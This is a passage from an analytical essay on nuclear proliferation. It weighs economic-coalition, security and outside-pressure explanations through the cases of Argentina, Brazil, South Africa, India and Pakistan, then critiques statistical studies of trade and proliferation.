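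Brazil's nuclear policy therefore changed direction twice in about two years. Each time, its economic strategy changed too, and there was no new military danger. The match is imperfect, because Kubitschek resisted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but welcomed foreign carmakers. Brazil was also far from being able to build a bomb, so these presidents were deciding who would control an infant nuclear industry.

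Argentine reformers had less success. President Arturo Frondizi accepted an IMF programme and let foreign companies exploit the country's oil while the government tried to rein in the nuclear programme. After the 1976 coup, the economy minister, José Martínez de Hoz, objected to the nuclear programme's cost, but the navy protected the programme, as it had under Frondizi.

### The agreements of 1980 to 1994

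| Date | Nuclear step | Governments | Economic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Agreement to cooperate on nuclear fuel | Military in both countries | Protected industry, but growing exports and foreign debt |
| 1985 | Joint committee on nuclear policy | Elected civilians: Alfonsín and Sarney | Cautious reform in Argentina, nationalist policy in Brazil |
| 1987–88 | The presidents visit each other's restricted plants | Alfonsín and Sarney | Brazil suspends payments on its foreign debt |
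| 1990 | Both countries renounce nuclear weapons | Menem and Collor | Rapid opening in both |
| 1991 | Agreements on mutual and IAEA inspection | Menem and Collor | Rapid opening in both |
| 1994 | Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone takes effect in both | Menem and Franco | Open in Argentina, mixed in Brazil |

The 1980 agreement is hard to reconcile with the claim that only liberalizing governments cooperate on nuclear matters, because the generals who signed it ruled by force and still protected much of their countries' industry. Solingen replies that they had a mixed economic strategy, in which they relied increasingly on foreign loans, foreign companies and industrial exports, and left much of economic policy to bankers, industrialists and technical experts. Their nuclear policy was also mixed, since they rejected the NPT but did not build weapons. This description is fair, but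 a "mixed" coalition could be used to explain almost any half-measure.

The chronology that Monteiro and Debs compiled suggests that the cooperation of 1980 was not restraint. In 1977 the American vice president, Walter Mondale, tried to persuade West Germany not to supply nuclear technology to Brazil, and Argentina and Brazil responded with a joint call for nuclear collaboration. Argentina began enriching uranium in secret in 1978, and Brazil started its own secret programme in 1979. By working together, they hoped to get round American export controls. The agreement is therefore consistent with Solingen's claim that inward-looking governments refuse to give up the nuclear option. But it counts against the outside-pressure explanation, because the pressure at first pushed both countries towards the technology that Washington wanted to deny them.

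The visits of 1987 and 1988 are harder for Solingen to explain. Argentina and Brazil removed much of the reason for suspicion by showing each other their restricted plants, and they began in the year Brazil stopped paying its creditors. She is right that there was no breakthrough under the presidents of the time, because neither country yet accepted inspection of all its facilities. Part of the Brazilian military also continued a parallel programme that could have led to a weapon. But the trust that made the renunciation of 1990 possible had grown before either country adopted thorough market reform.

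Brazil had also rejected a proposed nuclear explosion before it had democracy or reform. In 1984 the air force proposed setting one off in March 1985, just before the handover to civilians, as a symbol of what military rule had achieved. President João Figueiredo, himself a general, refused because he feared the foreign reaction and saw no benefit to the country's security. Those reasons fit the outside-pressure and security explanations at least as well as Solingen's.

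Her explanation works best for 1990. Carlos Menem had been president of Argentina for sixteen months, and Fernando Collor had governed Brazil for eight. Their reforms were too new to have created many exporters. Menem had even won office as a Peronist who promised higher wages, and adopted his market programme only afterwards. The change in nuclear policy therefore followed a new economic strategy, not a new group of supporters. Both men also wanted to align their countries with the United States. American goodwill would help bring in loans and investment, so their economic and diplomatic aims are hard to separate.

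Brazil's ratification of the inspection agreements provides evidence, missing for South Korea, that economic officials openly pushed for nuclear restraint against nationalist opposition, as Solingen would expect. Collor resigned in 1992 over a corruption scandal. His successor, Itamar Franco, courted nationalists and officers, attacked the international lenders and endorsed statements about Brazil's nuclear sovereignty. Yet the lower house of Congress approved the agreements in late 1993 under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries.

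Argentina and Brazil had last fought each other in 1828, which helps to explain why they could give up so much so easily. It also limits what the two cases can prove, because market reform ended nuclear programmes that neither country needed for its defence. A government that fears invasion might not respond to reform in the same way.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and was working on a seventh when F.W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He decided that year to end the programme and gave the written order to dismantle the weapons in February 1990. The country joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal until March 1993 that the weapons had existed.

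The security explanation fits this sequence well. South African troops had fought in Angola since 1975, and the government feared the Soviet-backed Cuban forces there, which numbered about 50,000 by 1988. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that the Cubans would leave and that Namibia, which South Africa ruled, would become independent. De Klerk mentioned this agreement and the fall of the Berlin Wall when he explained his decision to parliament. He added that the weapons had become an obstacle to better foreign relations.

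South Africa's isolation was costly. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew their short-term loans, and the government had to freeze repayments. The US Congress imposed trade and investment sanctions the following year. Because these penalties were a response to apartheid, giving up the bomb made economic sense only once de Klerk intended to negotiate an end to white rule. After that, a secret arsenal could have spoiled the country's return to world markets.

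In her 1994 article, Solingen mentions South Africa's entry into the treaty as an example of her pattern, but the country had no liberalizing coalition like Argentina's. De Klerk's National Party had long relied on state employees and subsidised white farmers. Business leaders had pressed for change since the mid-1980s, when some travelled to Zambia to meet the exiled African National Congress (ANC), but most tariff cuts came after 1994, under the ANC. As with Sadat, the theory explains de Klerk's decision only if he acted in the hope of regaining trade. South Africa also exported gold and other minerals throughout the years it was building its bombs, so dependence on exports had not kept it from building them.

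Many people suspect that de Klerk's real motive was to keep nuclear weapons from a future black government. The timing lends this some support, since he gave the written order to dismantle the weapons about two weeks after releasing Nelson Mandela from prison. Officials also destroyed most of the programme's technical records before he revealed it. But the government kept the highly enriched uranium in the country under international inspection, so the ANC inherited the most valuable ingredient. De Klerk had good reason not to admit to such a motive, so his silence is weak evidence against it.

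South Africa is a poor case for deciding among the three causes because all of them changed within about fifteen months. The end of the war removed the need for the weapons. The coming change of regime made access to foreign markets possible and meant that someone else would soon control the arsenal, and both gave de Klerk reason to hurry.

### India before it opened its economy

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, when it had one of the most protected economies outside the communist world. Solingen connects the two policies because Indian leaders rejected both foreign economic influence and the NPT as forms of Western domination. Military danger seems to have mattered less than outsiders assumed. *The Imagined Arsenal*, a study of newly opened Indian papers, finds that leaders in 1973 and 1974 did not consider a Chinese invasion or nuclear attack a credible threat.

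The government that took office in 1977 under Morarji Desai was friendlier to private business, and Desai strongly opposed nuclear weapons. Work on them slowed and then resumed when Indira Gandhi returned to power in 1980, as Solingen's theory predicts. Gandhi prepared another test in 1983 but called it off under American pressure, according to the Indian Defence Review.

Her son Rajiv Gandhi is a harder case. He loosened some economic controls and import barriers, and in 1988 he agreed with Pakistan that neither country would attack the other's nuclear facilities. Solingen notes that the two policies coincided. But Kampani (1998), in *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence*, reports that Gandhi also authorised usable weapons in 1988, and that India had a small secret arsenal by 1990. Engineers made the devices smaller and sturdier, added safety systems and adapted aircraft to carry them.

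V.P. Singh, who succeeded Gandhi in December 1989, could have tested but decided against it. He later said that India was too weak economically to withstand sanctions. Mukerji (2022), in *Why PM V P Singh avoided Nuclear Tests*, gives the more political reason that a test would have pushed Western countries towards Pakistan while Punjab and Kashmir were in revolt. Both reasons concern foreign reactions, but only the fear of sanctions is economic.

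### The test that Rao called off

In 1991 India was so short of foreign currency that it had to pledge its gold to borrow abroad. The new prime minister, P.V. Narasimha Rao, and his finance minister, Manmohan Singh, devalued the rupee, cut tariffs and invited foreign companies in. When the head of defence research told Rao that a bomb was ready to test, Rao replied that they should wait for the economy to improve.

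Rao did not slow the weapons programme. Parts of Vinay Sitapati's biography of him, reprinted in Prasannan's *Roaring to go*, describe missile tests in 1993 and 1994 and a trial in which an aircraft dropped a bomb without its plutonium core. An official asked Manmohan Singh for extra money under a harmless budget heading. When Singh asked what it was for, the official said, "I don't think you want to know." In *Narasimha Rao and the Bomb*, the defence analyst K. Subrahmanyam recalls that Rao later told an official inquiry he had cut the ordinary defence budget because the nuclear deterrent had priority. India's leading liberalizer thus protected the nuclear programme while cutting other military spending, the opposite of what Solingen expects liberalizers to do.

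In November 1995 Indian scientists recommended two or three tests by February 1996. Governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, and the scientists wanted to test before the ban. Rao asked the finance ministry what a test would cost the economy. Montek Singh Ahluwalia, its senior official, remembers warning him that foreign reactions would be very negative and that the recovery was not yet strong. Some officials in Rao's office were more confident because India had rebuilt its foreign currency reserves.

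Rao nevertheless let the preparations continue. Around 12 December, a week before the planned date, he allowed soldiers to lower a device into the test shaft. By then American satellites had detected activity at the site. Burr (2013) published an American telegram of 10 December that expressed "grave concerns", and the American ambassador soon showed Rao's principal secretary a photograph of the site. *The New York Times* reported the preparations on 15 December. Rao then stopped the test, and President Clinton telephoned him to make sure it did not go ahead.

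If Rao really meant to test, this order of events favours the outside-pressure explanation. He had heard the economic warning and gone ahead, and he stopped only after the Americans confronted his government. But his intentions are in dispute. A further extract from Sitapati's book on Scroll.in lists three theories that fit the known facts:

- Rao intended to test and gave way to the United States.
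- He never intended to test, and the Americans misread the signs.
- He staged the preparations so that the Americans would see them, which demonstrated India's capability and gave his scientists time to finish a hydrogen bomb.

The journalist Shekhar Gupta, in ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary*, doubts that there was ever a firm plan to test. In his account, Rao commissioned studies of the political and economic effects, learned that sanctions could be disastrous and decided against a test long before Washington became alarmed. Rao feared that prices would rise just before an election. This would strongly support Solingen's theory, because a reforming leader would have given up a test after his own advisers warned him of the consequences. However, Gupta's article describes only cursory plans, which is hard to reconcile with a device in the shaft.

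Rao told Subrahmanyam that there had been no consensus and that economists, administrators and scientists had all been divided. In January 1996 American intelligence analysts thought a test unlikely because they believed Rao wanted to avoid sanctions and continue his reforms. According to the Deccan Herald's report on the same files, they also thought he wanted to be remembered as the architect of India's economic revolution. The analysts' reasoning was sensible, but as outsiders they were guessing at his motives.

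Then Rao reconsidered. He asked for a second economic study in February 1996, and Clinton telephoned again in March. On 8 May, with voting in the national election almost over, Rao told his chief defence scientist to be ready to test. He cancelled the order when it became clear he had lost. The prospect of sanctions had not changed much since December, but voters could no longer punish him for higher prices. If this account is right, economic fears affected when Rao was willing to test more than whether he was willing at all. He later said he would have tested if he had returned to office.

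### Why Vajpayee went ahead

Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the BJP took over from Rao in May 1996 and immediately ordered tests, but withdrew the order when he saw that his government would fall. He returned to office in March 1998. According to The Quint, he told the scientists on 28 March to prepare as fast as they could. India tested on 11 and 13 May.

Nothing suggests that he listened to the economic ministries as Rao had. According to the Indian Defence Review, the finance ministry had long opposed testing, while the foreign and defence ministries were ready for it. Business Standard reported that senior finance officials were meeting on 13 May 1998 to work out whether foreign investors would leave and how the country would pay for its imports. They may have made some of these calculations earlier, but they were still asking basic questions after the explosions.

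The losses were probably easier to bear than they would have been in 1995. Gupta notes that India had only just recovered from near-bankruptcy then and still depended heavily on international lenders. Growth through foreign trade and capital had since made the country better able to survive a penalty. This is a problem for any theory in which economic integration always strengthens restraint, because success in world markets also builds the reserves a government needs to withstand such penalties.

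Vajpayee justified the tests to Clinton by pointing to China's nuclear weapons and its help to Pakistan. *Toward Pokhran II (2004)* also attributes India's nuclear weapons to an acute threat. Kampani thinks such a threat may explain why India wanted weapons, but not why it tested them in 1998. Relations with China had improved since the late 1980s, and India already had a secret deterrent. Pakistan tested a new missile, the Ghauri, in April 1998, but Vajpayee had already told the scientists to prepare for the tests.

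Kampani attributes the decision to domestic politics. The BJP had raised its share of the vote from 7 per cent in 1984 to about 25 per cent in 1998, but it was some 70 seats short of a majority and needed a dozen allies, who would not accept the most divisive parts of its Hindu nationalist programme. A nuclear test offended none of these allies and appealed to voters well beyond the party's base. In polls taken soon afterwards, more than 90 per cent of Indians approved of it. The nuclear scientists also needed a success. They had once promised 10,000 megawatts of nuclear electricity by 1980, but India had 1,800 in 1998.

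### Two defences of the theory

India's weapons programme was much older than its market reforms, as Solingen's supporters can point out. This helps to explain why Rao kept the arsenal he inherited, but not why he expanded it. Nor does it explain the tests, which were a new decision taken seven years after the economy began to open. A theory based on economic costs should work best for the tests, because they carried a large penalty, while the penalty for keeping weapons in secret had been fairly small.

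The other defence is that the BJP led a nationalist coalition, as Solingen implied in 1994 when she noted the party's growing support among industries that competed with imports. Outlook India's *How To Ride The Storm*, written just before the party's first budget, calls India both "nuclear" and "swadeshi", the Indian term for economic self-reliance. But the same article says the finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, would probably have carried out market reforms in an earlier government. Over the next few years the BJP let foreign companies into the insurance business and removed most import quotas.

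The BJP can therefore be classed as inward-looking by its promises or as liberalizing by its actions. Its promises are arguably the fairer guide, since it ordered the tests within ten days of taking office. Other scholars agree that its nationalism mattered, but they do not mean economic nationalism. Hymans emphasises Vajpayee's hostility to Pakistan. Frey (2004), in *Elite Perception and Biased Strategic Policy Making*, studied articles in five English-language Indian newspapers and concluded that military threats permitted the bomb but did not make it necessary. He gives more weight to the wish for status and to resentment of the NPT. A government could hold such views whether its supporters depended on protected markets or on exports.

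Rao's conduct damages this defence more than the BJP's mixed economic record does. If he was ready to test in May 1996, then the leader who opened India's economy wanted much the same nuclear policy as the nationalist who replaced him. Solingen could reply that Rao led a minority government under pressure from the BJP, and that weak liberalizers often give way to nationalists. But Subrahmanyam recalls that the BJP put little pressure on Rao in parliament because he had privately assured Vajpayee that the programme was on track.

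### Pakistan under Bhutto, Zia and Sharif

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto came to power in December 1971, days after India had defeated Pakistan and helped its eastern half become Bangladesh. He launched the weapons programme within weeks and also nationalised much of Pakistan's industry. Because an inward-looking coalition took power in the same month that the danger to Pakistan increased, domestic politics and security explain the programme equally well.

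General Zia ul-Haq, who overthrew Bhutto in 1977, wanted closer economic and military ties with the West. He proposed that India and Pakistan renounce nuclear weapons together, but his scientists continued to enrich uranium. Solingen sees this ambiguity as a way to satisfy rival groups at home. It also brought few penalties, because the United States needed his help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. By 1987 Pakistan probably had a usable weapon.

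The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in October 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. Nawaz Sharif first became prime minister the following month. In 1991 his government told the Americans that it might sign the NPT without India if they restored the aid, and it reportedly froze part of the weapons programme. Moeen Qureshi, a former World Bank official who led a caretaker government in 1993, also tried to freeze nuclear work. Both men favoured restraint, as Solingen would expect, although the loss of aid gave any government a reason to do so. Neither had much control over the programme, which belonged to the army and the president. Benazir Bhutto, who governed before and after them, complained that the army had not told her what it was doing.

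Sharif was back in office when India tested in May 1998. Brigadier Naeem Salik, a former arms control official quoted by Dawn, says the finance minister, Sartaj Aziz, was the most prominent opponent of a Pakistani test because it would damage the economy. This looks like the objection from an economic ministry that Solingen's theory predicts. But Aziz told the newspaper he had argued that American money and conventional arms would not be enough without a security guarantee. Since Washington would not give one, he thought Pakistan had no choice but to test.

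Accounts also differ on whether Sharif wanted to test. Strobe Talbott, the American official who tried to dissuade him, found him "nearly paralysed with exhaustion, anguish and fear" and believed Sharif would not have tested if left to himself. But the army chief, Jehangir Karamat, says Sharif telephoned from Kazakhstan and asked him to start preparing. Pakistan tested on 28 May.

NBR's *Nuclear Developments in India and Pakistan* argues that Pakistan's secret weapons already seemed to deter India, and that Sharif would probably have lost office if he had not responded to India's tests. On this view he was thinking of his political survival, as Solingen says leaders do. But his survival depended on matching India, and the businessmen who had supported him could not protect him from the public and the army. Solingen makes an exception for liberalizers with inward-looking neighbours, but it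 covers Sharif only if the BJP counts as inward-looking. Her account of both countries therefore depends on the same doubtful classification.

The table compares the five cases. The last three columns give the fit with each explanation.

| Country | Coalition | Threat | Outside pressure | Outcome | Coalition explanation | Security explanation | Outside-pressure explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
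| Argentina | Mixed, then liberalizing from 1989 | No serious enemy | American export controls | Renounced weapons in 1990 | Good, especially on timing | Explains restraint but not timing | Partial; controls first led to secret enrichment |
| Brazil | Mixed, then liberalizing from 1990 | No serious enemy | American export controls | Renounced weapons in 1990 | Good, but trust grew before reform | Explains restraint but not timing | Partial; fear of foreign reaction helped stop a test in 1984 |
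| South Africa | Nationalist, hoping to regain markets from 1989 | Cuban troops in Angola, leaving from 1989 | Heavy sanctions, mainly over apartheid | Dismantled six weapons from 1990 | Partial; economic opening came later | Good | Partial; sanctions were not mainly about the bomb |
| India | Liberalizing from 1991; disputed in 1998 | China and Pakistan, not clearly worse in 1998 | American warnings and threat of sanctions | Weapons by 1990, tests in 1998 | Poor, except perhaps for the delay in 1995 | Explains the weapons better than the tests | Explains the delay in 1995 but not the tests |
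| Pakistan | Inward-looking under Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, mixed under Zia, liberalizing under Sharif | India throughout, acute in 1971 and 1998 | Aid cut off in 1990; offers of aid in 1998 | Weapons by about 1987, tests in 1998 | Good for Bhutto, poor for Sharif | Good | Poor |

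## What the statistical studies show about trade and nuclear weapons

India fits Solingen's explanation poorly and Argentina fits it well, but five cases are too few to show which is typical. Statistical studies address this question by including every country with usable data, even the many that never sought a bomb and that historians of nuclear weapons seldom write about.

### One row for each country and year

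These studies arrange their data in a table with one row per country per year. The row for Brazil in 1975 might record how rich the country was, how much it traded, who its allies were and whether it was seeking nuclear weapons. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) compiled one of the most widely used lists of nuclear programmes, which distinguishes between exploring the idea of a weapon, pursuing one and acquiring one. Gartzke and Kroenig treat this list and another, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, as the field's standard measures. Researchers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, treated Singh and Way's categories as correct when checking their own forecasts.

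The usual tool is a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country will enter a stage in a given year if it has not entered it before. A simple version looks like this, where *p* is that chance:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × trade openness + *c* × threat + …

A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the historical record. If *b* is negative, countries that trade more are less likely to start a weapons programme than countries that trade less but are alike on everything else in the model.

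Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed country has a 0.25 per cent chance of starting a programme in any year, and that *b* is −0.02 for each percentage point of trade openness. A country 40 points more open then has a chance of about 0.11 per cent. Over thirty years, the closed country has a 7.2 per cent chance of starting and the open one 3.3 per cent. The open country's risk is less than half the closed country's, but most countries of both kinds never start, so a researcher needs a great many countries to be sure that the difference is not luck.

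Singh and Way also used a multinomial logit, which estimates the chances of being in each of several categories and allows a cause to matter at one stage but not another. This suits Solingen's theory, which concerns who wants a bomb rather than who gets one. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counts nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) with sensitive help from abroad. He finds that foreign help and industrial capacity both make acquisition more likely, and concludes that ability explains acquisition better than desire does. Even if he is right, coalitions could still influence which countries try to get the bomb.

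### Singh and Way's result

Singh and Way found that nuclear proliferation was strongly associated with a country's level of economic development, the threats it faced, the lack of a great-power guarantee and low integration in the world economy. They measured integration by trade openness, and liberalization by the change in openness over time. The integration result is the best-known statistical support for the economic explanation.

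The security explanation predicts two of the other three results, so the study does not distinguish between that explanation and Solingen's. Miller would also expect the trade result, since Washington can cut off little from a country that trades little.

The association could also arise even if trade does not cause nuclear restraint. Large countries usually trade a smaller share of their output than small ones, because they can buy and sell more at home. They are also more likely to have the industry needed to build a bomb and the ambition to be a great power. If a statistical model does not fully account for country size, some of the effect of size will appear as an effect of trade.

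A weapons programme can also reduce trade. Sanctions did this to Iran and North Korea, so their low trade was partly a result of their nuclear programmes. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only trade figures from before a programme began. But countries choose their economic strategies, and a government that already plans to build a bomb may choose not to depend on foreigners. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes the same difficulty with the treaty, which some countries joined because they had never wanted nuclear weapons.

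### Jo and Gartzke did not measure trade

Jo and Gartzke's main study, published in 2007 and covering 1939 to 1992, does not test Solingen's theory because it has no measure of trade. Some people treat it as a second test of the theories that Singh and Way tested. Jo and Gartzke cite Solingen when they discuss regime type, which they measure by how democratic a country is.

The study does include a detailed measure of a country's ability to build a bomb. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, give each country a point for each of seven resources it has, including uranium deposits, nuclear engineers, nitric acid production and electricity.

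They concluded that claims about the influence of domestic politics on nuclear decisions "are much exaggerated". Their finding was that democracy made little difference, as Solingen had already argued in 1994.

### Personal dictators

Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, think scholars found no effect of regime type because they compared democracies with dictatorships of every kind. In their view, the dictatorships that matter are those in which one man dominates the state and neither the army nor a ruling party can restrain him.

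A competent army could protect such a ruler from foreigners but could also overthrow him. Saddam Hussein restricted communication even among his senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan or train together. A nuclear programme gives military power to scientists, who are much less likely to stage a coup. The ruler may also want the prestige, and few people around him can object to the cost. If foreign governments impose sanctions, he can blame them for the country's poverty.

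Way and Weeks identified these rulers using eight questions, such as whether high office depended on the leader's personal favour and whether he personally controlled the security forces. Country specialists had already answered the questions for other purposes. On Jo and Gartzke's list of programmes, personal dictatorships were seeking nuclear weapons in 5.4 per cent of their country-years from 1946 to 2009, compared with about 2.7 per cent for all other governments. On an updated version of Singh and Way's list, the figures were 7 and 2.1 per cent. The difference remained when Way and Weeks added controls.

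Personal dictators were therefore twice as likely to be seeking weapons according to one list and more than three times as likely according to the other. These figures are also based on shares of years rather than decisions, so one long programme is counted many times. Iraq alone accounts for thirty rows under Jo and Gartzke's dates.

Solingen's theory explains many of the same cases as Way and Weeks's, since Qaddafi, Saddam and the Kims were all both personal dictators and economic nationalists. Way and Weeks object that she does not connect the choice of economic strategy to any particular political institutions. They are right, but this also means that the two theories sometimes make different predictions. India was a democracy when it prepared its 1974 test, and Way and Weeks describe the juntas of Argentina and Brazil as non-personal. All three countries had heavily protected economies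 and are on Jo and Gartzke's list of states with nuclear weapons programmes. These cases support Solingen's theory over Way and Weeks's, though less strongly if Hymans is right that Argentina never wanted a bomb.

A personal dictator who depended on exports and sought nuclear weapons would support Way and Weeks's argument. Park Chung-hee comes close, but his weapons programme had already begun by the time he gave himself almost unlimited powers in 1972.

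Way and Weeks cite a finding that counts against part of their reasoning. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions were more likely to destabilise personal dictators than other autocrats, because personal dictators often depend on money from abroad to pay their followers. If so, these rulers have more to fear from an economic penalty than Way and Weeks suggest. Way and Weeks reply that this may be a selection effect, since other autocrats might risk sanctions only when they have strong support at home.

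Researchers have also proposed other domestic theories. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013) links nuclear programmes to leaders who had once been rebels. Each new theory gives researchers another variable to add to their models, even though there are very few weapons programmes to explain.

### Bell's re-examination

Bell (2016), in *Examining explanations for nuclear proliferation*, tested 31 variables from earlier studies in three ways to see how many of these results would hold up if researchers had made slightly different choices.

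Extreme bounds analysis repeats the same test with different control variables. With 31 variables, each one can be tested alongside 4,060 different sets of three others. If trade openness reduces the risk of a weapons programme in nearly all of these models, the result is robust. If the effect disappears or changes direction in many of them, a finding published from just one model may be due to a chance choice of controls.

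In cross-validation, the researcher fits a model to part of the data and tests how well it predicts the rest. This catches models that only fit the quirks of a few countries. Accuracy is no use as a score, because Miller's figures imply a new programme in only about one country-year in 400, so a model that always predicted "no programme" would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A useful model has to assign higher risks to countries that started programmes than to those that did not.

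A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. One tree might first separate threatened countries from safe ones, then separate the threatened ones by how much they trade. Unlike an ordinary regression, a random forest can detect that trade matters only in threatened countries, or only above a certain level, without the researcher specifying that possibility in advance.

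In Bell's tests, no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. Some variables did better at fitting the data used to build the model, but they predicted other cases poorly, and little better than a very simple model did. This was as true of military threats and alliances as of trade, so the results don't favor the security explanation over Solingen's.

He did not conclude that the theories were false. Standard models tend to miss indirect effects, for instance if trade changes which party governs and that party then changes nuclear policy. The variables may also be poor measures of the theories' concepts. Most models also assume that a cause had the same effect in 1950 as in 1990.

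Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, tested that last assumption by building models on data from one period and using them to predict others. He found that the causes of proliferation have changed over time. This matters for Solingen's theory because, if trade began to restrain governments only when penalties appeared in the 1970s, a study that starts in the 1940s will include decades in which trade had no effect.

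### Whether the reply also removes the support

Solingen and Malnight agree with most of Bell's criticisms, and add that his 31 variables did not include the strength of the ruling coalition. Researchers commonly used trade openness, but Solingen and Malnight deny that it measures coalitions. For example, Park's turn to exports in 1964 would not have shown up in South Korea's data for that year, even in a measure of change in openness, because the exports came later.

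The reply is fair, but it also applies to evidence that supports Solingen's theory. If trade openness does not measure coalitions, Singh and Way's finding that less integrated countries are more prone to proliferate does not support the theory, just as Bell's failure to find a robust effect does not count against it.

Trade openness overstates economic integration in oil states whose rulers distrust the world economy, and understates it in large countries that trade mostly at home. Because these errors are not random, they can make the estimated effect of coalitions too large or too small. Her supporters therefore cannot infer that the true effect is larger than the one Singh and Way found. That would follow if the errors were random, since random errors usually make a real effect look smaller.

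Solingen and Malnight rest their own case on comparative history, where they see a strong association since the 1970s between turning to the world economy and giving up nuclear weapons. They also report that policy-makers increasingly link a state's nuclear intentions to the strength of coalitions that want more openness, which is evidence that the theory has become influential but not that it is correct.

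The security variables have a similar weakness. Bell suggests that measures of threat may do badly because a threat affects policy only if leaders perceive it.

### How few cases there are

Jo and Gartzke's data on industrial capacity have 8,278 rows, but they list only 21 countries that ever had a nuclear weapons programme. Germany and Japan ended theirs in 1945, and Solingen's theory does not cover the five recognised nuclear states. After 1970, Jo and Gartzke record 12 starts or restarts in 11 countries: South Africa and South Korea in 1971, India and Pakistan in 1972, Iraq in 1973, Iran in 1974 and again in 1984, Argentina in 1976, Brazil in 1978, Romania in 1981, and North Korea and Yugoslavia in 1982.

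Solingen treats two of the leaders responsible for the 12 starts, Park and the shah of Iran, as liberalizers. How strongly this supports her theory depends on how many of the world's governments were liberalizing at the time. If liberalizers accounted for half of all country-years and coalitions made no difference, about six of the 12 starts should have come under liberalizers, and two or fewer would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. If liberalizers accounted for only a quarter, two or fewer would occur by chance 39 per cent of the time.

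The result also depends on a few doubtful classifications. The shah's programme may have been entirely civilian, and Solingen herself calls the economic strategy of the Argentine and Brazilian generals mixed. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to her theory.

| Classification | Starts under liberalizers | If liberalizers made up half of country-years | If they made up a quarter |
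|---|---|---|---|
| Park and the shah count as liberalizers | 2 of 12 | 2 per cent | 39 per cent |
| The shah's programme is left out as civilian | 1 of 11 | 0.6 per cent | 20 per cent |
| The Argentine and Brazilian generals count as liberalizers too | 4 of 12 | 19 per cent | 84 per cent |

This calculation is rough. It treats each start as independent, although Pakistan was reacting to India and Brazil to Argentina, and it ignores threats and alliances. But a more elaborate model would rely on the same 12 starts and could not make them any more certain.

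Park's case is awkward for Solingen and Malnight because a direct measure of coalitions would class his government as firmly liberalizing, even though it started a weapons programme. Trade figures don't reflect his liberalizing strategy, so researchers who relied on them might not notice that his case contradicts the theory.

### Egypt, and the dates of other programmes

The updated version of Singh and Way's list includes Egypt as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1965 to 1974. Jo and Gartzke leave Egypt off their list because Nasser's ambitions never produced a real programme, as Egypt failed to get the large reactors it needed to make plutonium.

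The second version fits Solingen's theory very well, because an inward-looking government seeks the bomb and the effort ends in the year Sadat opens the economy. In the first version, Egypt is a protected economy that never had a programme. Her theory allows for such countries, but each one weakens the statistical association. Jo and Gartzke also record nine programmes that ended after 1970, four of them under governments that Solingen regards as liberalizing (South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil). Adding Egypt would bring the count to five out of ten.

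Egypt arguably belongs in a test of a theory about what governments want. Kroenig reports that it asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help in the 1960s, and that both refused. Excluding a country because suppliers turned it down confuses a lack of means with a lack of interest. But Nasser signed the NPT in 1968, so 1974 is a strangely late end date for his programme.

Other dates on Jo and Gartzke's list now look wrong, partly because governments have released more documents since 2006. They date the end of South Korea's programme to 1975, the year the country ratified the NPT, but Park did not suspend Project 890 until December 1976. They date the end of Taiwan's to 1976 and omit its plutonium work in the 1980s. That omission makes the evidence for Solingen's theory look stronger than it is, because an export-minded government appears to have stopped for good.

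The dates for Iraq could mislead a study of trade even more. The list has Iraq's programme running until 2002, about ten years after inspectors had ended it, and Iraq was under United Nations sanctions for all of that time. Combining these dates with trade figures would make Iraq seem to be a country cut off from world markets and seeking nuclear weapons year after year. But neither its isolation nor its apparent pursuit of weapons in those years had anything to do with which coalition was in power.

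Even the rule for dating secret programmes can add cases of weapons programmes to the data. When Jo and Gartzke had no record of a decision to build weapons, they dated a suspect state's programme to the year its nuclear activity noticeably increased, and ordering power reactors could count as activity. Their data therefore record Iran as having a weapons programme from 1974, the year it founded its atomic energy organisation and signed a fuel contract with the United States.

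### What a fair test would need

Statistical work since Bell's article has mostly tried to improve forecasts of proliferation rather than measure coalitions directly. *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* (Lee, Lim and Yim, 2026) uses detailed trade data, but to see what countries are buying. The most informative product category was explosives for signalling, followed by certain inorganic chemicals and a type of pump. Such purchases may help to spot a weapons programme, but they reveal little about whether exporters could have prevented one.

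The eight questions that Way and Weeks used show how researchers could measure coalitions. Country specialists who did not know the purpose of the study could answer a fixed set of questions about each government, such as whether the ruling party depended on exporters or protected firms for money and whether the finance ministry could overrule the managers of state industry. They should score each camp separately, so that a mixed government would be recorded as mixed and nobody could assign it to one side afterwards. Readers could judge how far to trust the scores by how often two specialists disagreed about the same government.

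The study should start around 1970 and include only countries that could plausibly have built a bomb. Otherwise, a poor country with a protected economy and no engineers would count as a case of an inward-looking government choosing restraint, even though it couldn't have built a bomb. Solingen and Malnight note that scholars disagree widely about which countries belong in such a study, so the study would have to report results for several lists of countries.

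The choice of controls is harder. Way and Weeks borrow an example from labour economics: a study of how much education raises earnings should not compare only people in the same occupation, because education raises earnings partly by getting people into better occupations. Controlling for alliances could hide part of the exporters' effect in the same way, but leaving alliances out could credit exporters with restraint that Washington brought about. The right choice depends on whether the alliance or the export strategy came first, which historians have to establish country by country because it cannot be settled statistically.

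Researchers should also study decisions to end nuclear programmes separately from decisions to start them, because an export strategy that fails to prevent a programme, as South Korea's did under Park, may still make the programme easier to end.

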